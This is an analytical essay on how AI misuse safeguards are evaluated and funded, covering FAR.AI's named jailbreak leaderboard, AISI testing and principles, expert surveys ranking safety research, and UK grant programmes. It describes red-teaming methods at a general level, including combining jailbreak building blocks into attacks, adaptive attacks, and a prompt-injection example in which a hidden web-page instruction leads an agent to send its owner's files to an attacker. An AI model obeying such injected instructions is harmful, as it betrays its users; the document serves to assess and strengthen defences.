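AISI's Trends Report doesn't name the systems in its safeguard comparisons, so a customer or regulator can't use it to choose between products. In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published a comparison that names the systems it tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies on chemical, biological, explosive and hacking threats, and on radiological and nuclear threats as a single subject.

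The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The team first tried every attack on a few harmful requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. The remaining attacks went through a larger test and then a final one with 72 requests per subject. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one subject.

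| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. The difference between the companies is too large for any plausible flaw in the scoring to explain. It also fits AISI's view that effort matters more than capability, since all four models were their makers' flagships.

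These costs are estimates that assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The $14,200 in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, is a statistical lower bound, because the search found no working jailbreaks for those two models. A true success rate of up to about 0.3% is consistent with no successes in 1,000 random attempts. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could be as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks that the search missed.

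The scoring probably also missed some jailbreaks. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details the team expected. People who reviewed 600 answers found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology, the graders missed about a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to qualify as universal.

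Ten jailbreaks qualified in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the graders can't have been equally harsh on every jailbreak. None qualified in biology on Grok 4.5, which Timm and colleagues count as an improvement, though a fairly uncertain one given the graders' record. In the other four subjects, the expert's attacks produced at least as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

### A minimum standard

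Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a developer to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in their collection reliably produces usable help with these weapons or with hacking. They call this a low bar because several companies already use publicly described defences that meet it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard.

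The standard covers only fixed attacks, which are written in advance. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does, because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is adaptive, so a model can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to an attack that AISI has demonstrated. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure.

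A fixed collection of attacks also gets easier to pass over time. FAR.AI responsibly shares the full details with developers so that they can repair their models, but a company could then block these particular attacks without making its models much more robust to others. FAR.AI plans to revise the collection, and will need to do so often to keep the ranking informative.

### Three results for one model

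Results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, while AISI found some in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. The results are compatible because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and watch the classifiers respond, and they worked on the system before OpenAI had finished fixing it. FAR.AI sent fixed messages to the released model, so its result shows that familiar, low-effort attacks no longer work well.

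For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio sent the model harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts after OpenAI's limited release. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. A count of universal jailbreaks doesn't include this kind of failure, because a person who gets a direct answer doesn't need a jailbreak.

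OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. On a set of difficult examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases. OpenAI's 94.8% and SecureBio's 66% may differ mostly because the two organisations draw the line between dangerous biology and ordinary research in different places. They also used different prompts, and OpenAI may have changed the system between the tests. Either figure alone would give a misleading impression of the model.

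### What hours to defeat can show

Expert hours are useful for comparing two systems if the same people attack both with the same tools and knowledge. These conditions rarely hold for long. AISI's testers needed seven hours to break a biology safeguard in 2025 and about six to break a hacking safeguard in 2026, but they had better automated tools in 2026, so safeguards could have improved a great deal without the hours rising. A team also works faster when it has tested a company's products before.

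Once somebody has published a jailbreak, the hours until the company patches it may matter more than the hours the expert spent finding it.

Most importantly, we can't tell from a number of hours how many attackers would give up. AISI and collaborators at MIT and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS, suggest a way to estimate this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer estimates how much harm novices would cause without the model, given how long the work takes and how much time they are willing to spend. The developer then repeats the estimate with the model available and its safeguards on. The difference between the two estimates is the risk the model adds, measured, for example, in expected deaths per year.

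A simplified example shows why the result depends so much on who has to find the jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that takes 1,000 hours without a model and 400 hours with an unguarded one. Suppose also that half of those remaining give up with every 100 hours of work.

| Situation | Hours needed | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 400 | 63 |
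| Safeguards, but attackers copy a published jailbreak | About 400 | 63 |
| Safeguards, and each attacker spends 7 hours on a jailbreak | 407 | 60 |
| Safeguards, and each attacker spends 280 hours on a jailbreak | 680 | 9 |

In this example, the red team's seven hours doesn't show how many people the safeguard would deter. If everyone could defeat it in seven hours, it would deter almost nobody, because seven hours is a small part of a long project. But if novices needed 40 times as long as the expert and couldn't copy anyone's work, it would deter most of them.

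The halving rule is invented, and nobody has good data on the real pattern. People who would spend a year planning mass murder may not be put off by another month. The method is still valuable because developers must state such assumptions, so others can dispute them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) recommends updating the estimate after release, using a bounty programme or continued testing, since new jailbreaks will spread and more people will try them.

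The Frontier Model Forum is trying to rate individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) describes a draft that gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Added capability matters most and limits the overall rating. A jailbreak that gives hackers nothing they couldn't get from other tools scores zero for added capability. This is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because a rival model without safeguards has caught up, even though the jailbroken model is no safer. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

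### AISI's advice to developers

AISI has also published general advice on how developers should evaluate their own safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have to stop and what assumptions this rests on.
2. List the safeguards. They should include measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, measures that keep attackers from using it at all, and measures that keep the others effective over time.
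3. Collect evidence, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claims made at the start, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

The first step would prevent a lot of confusion. A company that promises to stop novices from making a biological weapon needs different evidence from one that promises to stop a state's hackers, and a seven-hour jailbreak might be acceptable under one promise but not the other. The last step is the weak point because the developer judges its own evidence and the principles don't define how much is enough.

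### Evidence for each kind of safeguard

Red-teaming suits classifiers and refusal training because a tester can attack a hosted model thousands of times for little money. The evidence for other safeguards takes different forms.

| Safeguard | Main published evidence | Who produced it | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Models trained with and without the filter, then attacked | Researchers who built the filters, including AISI's | Effect on very large models |
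| Unlearning and tamper resistance | Attempts to retrain the lost knowledge | Inventors and outside researchers | Effect on the most capable open-weight models |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Attacks on commercial models, and refusal rates in real traffic | Developers, bounty hunters, AISI and FAR.AI | How many attackers give up |
| Vetted access | Providers' rules, and attempts to rebuild restricted tools | Providers, AISI and SecureBio | How many dishonest applicants get in |
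| Account monitoring | Cases that providers chose to publish | Providers | What share of misuse they catch |
| Watermarks | Detection tests, and a live trial of answer quality | Developers and outside researchers | What share of harmful content carries a mark |

The filtering experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the paired models differ only in their training data. But the experiments used small language models, and the attackers were researchers with a fixed budget. Attacks on commercial models are more realistic, but the results go out of date quickly because a company can change its classifiers the following week.

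The number of reported failures is a poor basis for ranking the safeguards, because a safeguard with few known failures may have had few testers. Classifiers have many reported failures partly because hundreds of people have been paid to attack them. Vetted access has far fewer, but apparently no provider has published a test in which impostors applied for approval.

Bengio and colleagues say a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. They add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Their November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attributes the limited evidence partly to how quickly companies release models, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. They warn that governments may entrench measures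 that don't work if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

Some of the missing data are in the companies' records. A provider could report how many users stop after a refusal, how many reword the request and how many eventually get an answer, but it couldn't tell whether those who stopped had given up or gone elsewhere. If Claude Fable 5 refused 100 would-be attackers and 60 of them then got what they wanted from Grok 4.5, Anthropic would record 100 successes, although the safeguard had prevented at most 40 attacks.

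## An expert survey that ranks safeguard research for funders

Funders have grants to award this year, so they can't wait for companies to open their records. In place of the missing evidence, they can ask researchers what they would fund. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe it as the first study to quantify expert judgement across technical AI reliability and security research. (The lead author of *Deep Ignorance* is a different O'Brien.)

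### Two questions about 105 areas

The team divided the field into 105 research areas in 20 categories, using recent reviews and advice from about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers they had picked as examples of each area. Fifty-three answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

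- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team calls each area's score its promise and calculates it by multiplying average importance by average tractability, so the maximum is 25. They multiply the two because they think an area needs to do well on both to deserve priority. The team left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

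The area names can mislead a funder interested in misuse, so the table describes what respondents were rating. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | What it covers | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CBRN evaluations | Tests of what a model knows about these weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Tests of hacking and defensive skill | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
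| 33 | Continuous monitoring | Spotting intruders and dishonest insiders at the developer | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 |
| 38 | Data auditing and filtering | Tools for checking and filtering training data, and human feedback in pretraining | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) | 14.00 |
| 42 | Adversarial training | Training models to resist manipulation | 3.80 (5) | 3.60 (5) | 13.68 |
| 44 | Access control | Mostly controls on who can reach the model's weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
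| 48 | Tamper-proofing | Seals and enclosures for hardware | 3.57 (7) | 3.57 (7) | 12.76 |
| 51 | Jailbreak defence | Finding and blocking jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| 62 | Limiting harmful abilities | Pretraining that keeps a model from learning harmful tasks | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) | 10.08 |
| 67 | Targeted changes to behaviour | Unlearning and similar methods | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 |

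Three of these areas (continuous monitoring, access control and tamper-proofing) mainly stop people from stealing or sabotaging a model. That still matters for misuse, but it is a different line of research from work on the safeguards their names suggest, which are monitoring customers' accounts, vetted access, and protecting open weights against fine-tuning.

Data filtering has the opposite problem, because it fits two areas. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is both a tool for cleaning training data (ranked 38th) and a way to keep a model from learning harmful tasks (62nd), so a funder could argue for either rank.

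Other safeguards have no rank. Watermarking got too few ratings, as did "mitigating harmful outputs", an area that covers output filtering and is probably the closest match to a classifier that screens answers. None of the 105 areas clearly covers vetted access or the monitoring of ordinary accounts.

### Why evaluations rank above safeguards

Six of the top ten areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues conclude that this work is still underfunded, although AI companies, governments and a few non-profits already do it. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured these areas wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented staff.

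The wording of the questions probably helped, because tractability requires "measurable" progress. A team that builds a new test of virology knowledge can point to the test after two years. A team that works on jailbreaks may spend that time fixing one weakness while attackers find another.

An evaluation also prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a virus, the developer still has to add a classifier or filter, or delay the release. The survey asked respondents to imagine that an area's solutions were in use, and it scored each area separately, so it can't show how useful an evaluation is without a good safeguard. The ranking is therefore not a reason to fund tests instead of safeguards.

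The importance question also mixes misuse with harm from a model's own behaviour. Evaluations of deception and scheming ranked third, and oversight of AI agents ranked fourth, with nine raters. Respondents may have been thinking more about models escaping control than about criminals. The threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion also disadvantages research on sexual deepfakes, which can ruin thousands of lives without reaching either figure.

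Comparisons within a category are more reliable, because the same people probably rated every area in it. In the robustness category, where each area had four importance ratings, controlling the outputs of untrusted models scored 17.00 and jailbreak defence scored 12.19. In the category on cybersecurity for AI models, measuring the cyber threat from advanced models scored 18.06 and access control scored 13.06. The raters seem to have preferred other work to these two kinds of protection, though there were only about four raters in each category.

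### How far one rater can move an area

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area. With so few per area, one person can change the ranking a good deal. Access control, for example, had four raters, whose scores averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. If one of them had scored tractability a point higher, that average would have risen to 3.00 and the promise score to 14.25, moving access control from 44th to 34th.

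The top of the ranking is just as sensitive to a single rater's scores. If one of the three raters of CBRN evaluations had scored the area a point lower on both questions, it would have fallen from second to 14th, though its score of 17.33 would still have been well above that of jailbreak defence. If one of the four raters of jailbreak defence had scored it a point higher on both questions, it would only have tied with data filtering at 14.00.

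So the order of the areas in the middle means very little. Only 2.14 points separate the 33rd area from the 51st. One person's change of mind could not close the gap between evaluations and most safeguards, but different small groups scored them, and one group may simply give higher marks.

Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. For limiting harmful abilities, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues report five tractability ratings with an average of 2.8 and a variance of 2.70. Only two sets of whole numbers fit these figures: 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. If the second set is the actual one, three of the five raters agreed that $10 million would buy significant progress and two strongly disagreed. The average may therefore reflect two opposing views that a funder should hear, rather than mild doubt shared by the group.

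The team acknowledges much of this, describing the results as directional and asking readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Their table of the 15 most promising areas is supposed to include only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The table actually lists the 15 areas with the highest products of the two scores.

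### Multiplying degrees of agreement

Multiplying the two numbers would make sense if they were real quantities. Suppose solving one problem would prevent 1,000 deaths, and a $10 million grant would get researchers a tenth of the way there. If partial progress brings proportional benefits, the grant would prevent 100 deaths. If solving another problem would prevent 150 deaths and the same grant would get researchers halfway there, it would prevent 75, so the first problem is the better one to fund.

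The survey could easily rank them the other way round, because agreement with a statement measures how sure someone is that a benefit passes a threshold, not how large the benefit is. A respondent might strongly agree that both solutions would significantly reduce severe harm and give each a 5 for importance. If they then gave the first a 2 for tractability and the second a 4, the scores would be 10 and 20.

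The ranking also depends on how the answers are numbered. "Strongly disagree" could just as well be 0 as 1, with "strongly agree" at 4. On that scale, access control would score 3.75 × 1.75, or 6.56, and tamper-proofing 2.57 × 2.57, or 6.61. The two areas would swap places without any respondent changing an answer.

The two criteria are still useful, because a funder should want to know how much a solution would help and how far the money would go. But it would be safer to look at the two averages separately, along with the spread of answers, than to rely on their product.

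### Who answered

About 90% of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did chose what to rate. Since the team had recruited many of them through their papers, respondents often worked in the areas they were scoring. They may have known these areas best, but they also stood to benefit from more funding for them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues hoped this bias would be about equal across fields if everyone rated their own, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous.

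Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the results, since specialists in several areas gave their own areas low ratings. It is harder to rule out that some fields are more self-critical than others. Security researchers routinely study why defences fail, which may make them pessimistic about what $10 million can achieve.

Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one gave a government body as their main employer. They are well placed to judge whether a method will work, but probably know less about what stops a hospital or a police force from using it.

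The responses also predate *Deep Ignorance* and most of the tests that showed how much longer experts now need to break the best biology safeguards. Those results might have led respondents to rate filtering and jailbreak defence as more tractable. But commercial classifiers improved partly because companies could use their own money and models, and an academic team with a grant might not have been able to do the same.

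### What $10 million buys

The survey used the same sum, $10 million, for every area so that respondents could compare them. But that is a lot of money for some kinds of research and very little for others. It would pay for about twenty computing contracts like the one for *Deep Ignorance*, excluding salaries, but would cover only a small part of the cost of developing a new kind of secure chip.

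O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues therefore list separately the areas where importance most exceeds tractability. Access control has the largest gap, at 2.00 points, followed by hardware and software supply-chain security, at 1.57. The list also includes the protection of model weights and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data and weights private during computation. They argue that these areas need coordinated programmes of two to five years costing more than $10 million, and that governments are best placed to pay. The work is complicated, applied engineering that spans hardware, software and machine learning, and small grants may never produce a finished system.

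This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. A respondent who disagreed that $10 million would bring progress might have thought that the work needed $100 million, or that nobody knew how to do it at any price. Only the first is a reason to spend more. Asking the same people about a larger sum would have shown which they believed.

The recommendation also leaves out most of the misuse safeguards. Jailbreak defence scored lower on tractability than confidential computing (3.25 against 3.43), so it might need a larger programme just as much, but it missed the list because respondents considered it less important. Data filtering, with scores of 4.00 and 3.50, is in neither the most promising areas nor the long-term ones, so funders get no advice about it beyond its rank.

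Neither question covers whether the work would happen without the grant (additionality). This matters a good deal for weight security, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has its own reasons to protect it from theft.

### Priorities without a ranking

Most expert exercises avoid ranking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its organisers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas, including those of AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, then revised the draft after several rounds of comments. The final document covers points of broad agreement. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues include it among the good overviews of the field that don't try to rank research directions.

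A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists the research directions that experts consider most urgent in each policy area. For biological and chemical weapons, these are studies of how much models help attackers, shared filters for training data, unlearning that resists tampering, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. For open-weight models, they include testing a model before release by retraining it to cause harm.

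The Singapore update gives some safeguards much higher priority than the survey did. Unlearning ranked 67th of 76 in the survey, but the update lists it as a priority for both biology and open weights. Both assessments could be right, because a problem can be urgent and still have poor prospects. Unlearning's record under outside attack is consistent with its middling tractability score of 3.00 in the survey, and the Singapore list has no equivalent score from which a funder could see this risk.

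Casper and colleagues also call data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release at present. *Deep Ignorance* supports this with experiments on language models, but Casper co-wrote that paper, so the endorsement isn't fully independent.

One advantage of a list like this is that more than 100 people could correct mistakes. Another is that it gives reasons in words, which can convey more than a score. On child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, for example, the update says that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. A funder could conclude from this, but not from a score for importance or tractability, that another watermarking method would help less than getting companies to use the existing ones.

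But people agree more easily that a subject matters than on which subject should get less funding. Participants from OpenAI, Huawei and government institutes could all accept a long list because none of them had to give up funding for their own field. A funder with £5 million and eight priorities needs another way to choose among them.

### A newer ranking with a different formula

Since the survey, others have tried to narrow the choice. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop et al., 2025) selects seven strategies against biological threats made with AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) ranks projects in AI security. It came from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for leading developers.

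Fourteen experts rated the importance of the projects at a workshop, and seven others rated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted the existing efforts on each project. The formula is

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term partly addresses the survey's gap on additionality. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the result. The adjustment is crude because three small projects may leave nearly all the work undone, and the count omits companies' secret work.

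Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. This allows for the fact that a 5 might stand for a benefit many times larger than a 4, but it also gives enormous weight to anyone who awards a 5.

The project that came first for cost-effectiveness, a public hub of security guidance and training materials, ranked there because of one person's rating. Its average importance was only 8.75. Given the published spread of the ratings and a panel of 14, that average is possible only if twelve people rated the hub, one of them chose a 5, which counted as 100 points, and the other eleven ratings totaled 5 points. If that person had chosen a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have left the top ten.

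Confidential computing did badly for a different reason. It ranked fourth for importance, at 42.73, but scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, about a hundredth of the hub's score. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, which agrees with what O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues found about security engineering. A funder who strictly followed the cost-effectiveness scores would build the hub and never start on the hardware, so the measure serves large projects poorly.

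After the hub, the experts gave their two highest scores for cost-effectiveness to ways to audit AI companies and to red-teaming specifications. Irregular sells both kinds of service, and its staff helped design the study. The paper discloses this prominently, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ratings may be sound, but a funder would want a second opinion before paying for either.

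The 18 priorities that Gekker and colleagues selected mostly concern protecting AI systems from theft and keeping AI agents under control. They don't include refusal training, unlearning or training data filtering, so a funder who wants numbers for those safeguards still has to use the answers that a handful of researchers gave in early 2025.

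## How the UK AI Security Institute divides its grants

AISI publishes its research priorities without scores. *Our Research Agenda* lists three considerations: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to provide the solution. The expert survey had no equivalent of the third, which a public funder needs to settle before paying for work that a company might do itself.

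### From a workshop to a grant

AISI drew its list of problems partly from workshops. *Academic Engagement*, a page AISI wrote under its old name, describes the first series, held at the hacking conference DEF CON 32. AISI staff and outside researchers discussed flaws in the software that generative AI runs on, the dangers of building models into other programs, and malicious use of open and closed models. AISI collected the most important research questions in a "problem book", which it used to set priority areas for outside collaborators.

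The research agenda is broader and includes hacking, other crime, science with both helpful and dangerous uses, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and society's ability to cope with widespread use of AI. One team works on safeguards against misuse, and two others deal with models that act against people's intentions. The control team looks for restrictions that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. The alignment team aims to build models that act as people intend.

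AISI then calls for proposals. Applicants to its Challenge Fund first send a short expression of interest. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor from its staff, who helps improve the proposal. The applicant then submits a full application, and AISI decides whether to fund it.

AISI changed its grant terms after applicants complained. According to the original call, *AISI Challenge Fund*, AISI could take 12 weeks to draw up a shortlist and another 12 to decide on a full application, and it normally paid only when a project ended. On its later *Grants* page, AISI promises to make each decision within four weeks and to pay monthly in arrears. The new terms make the fund more practical for a small charity that can't pay a researcher for half a year before the money arrives.

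AISI also rewrote the fund's priority areas to match its research agenda more closely. It announced the change in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, three months after the launch, when it had received over a hundred applications.

### The three safeguard problems

AISI describes the misuse research it most wants in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which sets out three problems.

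For hosted models, AISI wants better safety training, monitoring, vetted access and rapid repair of flaws. It also wants to guard against attacks through less obvious routes, such as dishonest insiders and the interfaces customers use to fine-tune models.

**Attacks by third parties.** The user is honest and the attacker is someone else, so checking the user's identity does not prevent these attacks. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page, and a software agent that reads the page might then send its owner's private files to the attacker. Attackers can also plant material in a model's training data or alter its weights directly.

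**Open-weight models.** Most safeguards fail once a model's weights are public, so AISI is interested in new ways to prevent misuse of these models and in ways to make society more resilient to it.

The research agenda gives more specific examples, including unlearning and data filtering that remove a narrow harmful ability without damaging others, and monitoring that catches harm cheaply. These problems match gaps in the evidence. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded a good deal of harmless medical text, and no unlearning method has held up well against outside attackers. AISI's choice of problems looks sensible, but it is much harder to find out how much money has gone to them.

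### Three programmes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the services and institutions that use AI | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | Make advanced models act as people intend |
| Opened | Autumn 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million planned, £4 million of it for the first phase | £5 million | £27 million from a coalition of funders |
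| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 20 | No list published | 60 in the first round |
| Who drew up the shortlist | Over 150 outside reviewers | AISI | AISI |
| Who made the final choice | AISI, after advice from an expert panel | AISI | A selection board, after advice from a separate panel |

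The Systemic Safety Grants were not meant to pay for safeguards on models. AISI's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), contrasts them with "model safety", which covers tests of harmful capabilities and technical measures to reduce risk. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists all 20 projects, whose topics include AI in judges' decisions, safety in high-hazard industries and AI training for union workers.

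Two of the projects are fairly closely related to misuse. The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-generated disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. A team led from Southampton is looking for ways to stop people using vision models to work out where a photograph was taken. Judging by the titles, none of the 20 involves developing a data filter, an unlearning method or a classifier for dangerous requests. AISI published the names of the projects and their leaders, but not the size of each award.

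Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the £8.5 million figure and puts the first phase at £4 million. Twenty awards of up to £200,000 each can't total more than £4 million, so at least £4.5 million should have remained for later phases. AISI planned to use the first results to choose larger projects, but its grants page doesn't mention a second phase.

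The Alignment Project started with over £15 million and grew when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applications had come from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to AISI's website for *The Alignment Project*, the first round totals over £27 million for over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. This average is more than twice the largest award available from either of the other programmes.

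AISI said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer, and its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the same in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's website now says applications are closed and that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

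Money may soon stop being the obstacle. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget included it. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. It doesn't mention grants, so AISI could spend all of it on its own staff and computers.

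### The missing list of Challenge Fund awards

The Challenge Fund is the programme most likely to have paid for misuse safeguards. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists safeguards as one of the programme's four areas, along with control, alignment and societal resilience. AISI appears to have published neither a list of the winners nor a breakdown of spending by area, so it is impossible to say which projects concern misuse safeguards or what they received.

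The UK government said in its press release of 5 March 2025, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. But a notice for the Challenge Fund on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025 and lists no awards.

It is unclear how much of the £5 million goes to each of the four subjects. AISI didn't promise equal shares in its call, and it welcomes proposals on other subjects. It also hasn't said that it spent the whole sum. The number of projects is uncertain too, because £5 million would pay for 25 of the largest awards or 100 of the smallest.

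AISI could publish each project's title, recipient, area and amount at almost no cost. It could withhold the details of a sensitive biology project and still publish the amount. Other funders need this information to avoid paying for the same work twice, and researchers need it to see which subjects are still short of money.

### What companies would pay for anyway

The Challenge Fund asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition economists call additionality. The press release describes work that needs the support only as a priority, so it's unclear whether AISI rejects a good proposal that could find money elsewhere.

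A simple calculation shows why additionality matters. If a project is worth V and has a probability p of going ahead without the grant, the grant adds

(1 − p) × V

Suppose a better classifier would prevent £10 million of harm, but there is a 90% chance that a company would build it without a grant. The expected benefit of funding the classifier is then £1 million. If a safeguard for open-weight models would prevent only £4 million of harm but has a 20% chance of being built without a grant, the expected benefit of funding it is £3.2 million.

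V has to reflect the chance that the research fails. If the £4 million assumes success and the open-weight safeguard has a one-in-four chance of working, the grant adds an expected £0.8 million and the classifier is the better choice. Additionality is therefore a poor reason to fund work on a neglected problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Companies have strong reasons to improve classifiers on their own products. Anthropic's more efficient classifiers save it money on every exchange, and fewer wrong refusals help it keep customers. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost more than twice the largest Challenge Fund award. An academic team with £200,000 is unlikely to add much to this work unless it has a new idea.

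Much of the same reasoning applies to attacks by third parties. A company that sells software agents will lose business if strangers can take control of them, so it has good reason to pay for defences.

The incentives are weaker for open-weight models. Making a model harder to tamper with may also make it less useful, as happened with TAR, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never be the developer's customers. The developer also can't charge for monitoring or repairing copies that other people run. Companies still do some relevant work. Anthropic tested data filtering on its own models, and OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning before releasing it.

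The Challenge Fund's awards may be too small for the most useful open-weight research. The computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* was worth $476,000, or roughly £350,000, so the largest award, £200,000, would have covered a little over half of it and left nothing for salaries. That amount would still be enough for a team to attack existing models, since fine-tuning costs little. If AISI wants more experiments that train models from scratch, it will have to offer larger grants or supply the computing itself, which it says it may do case by case.

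Companies often pay outsiders to test their models for flaws in private, and they support some research through a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a SecureBio project on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a University of Illinois project on the hacking risks of agents that use computers. Both projects measure what models can do. A company has much less reason to pay for a public comparison of safeguards in which it might come last, as SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did in FAR.AI's tests. Such public comparisons seem to me one of the best uses of a small grant.

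A grant can also add to public knowledge when a company is already doing the research, because the company may keep its results secret. A university could repeat the company's experiment and publish the result. Recipients of Systemic Safety Grants must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and must release any software under an open-source licence.

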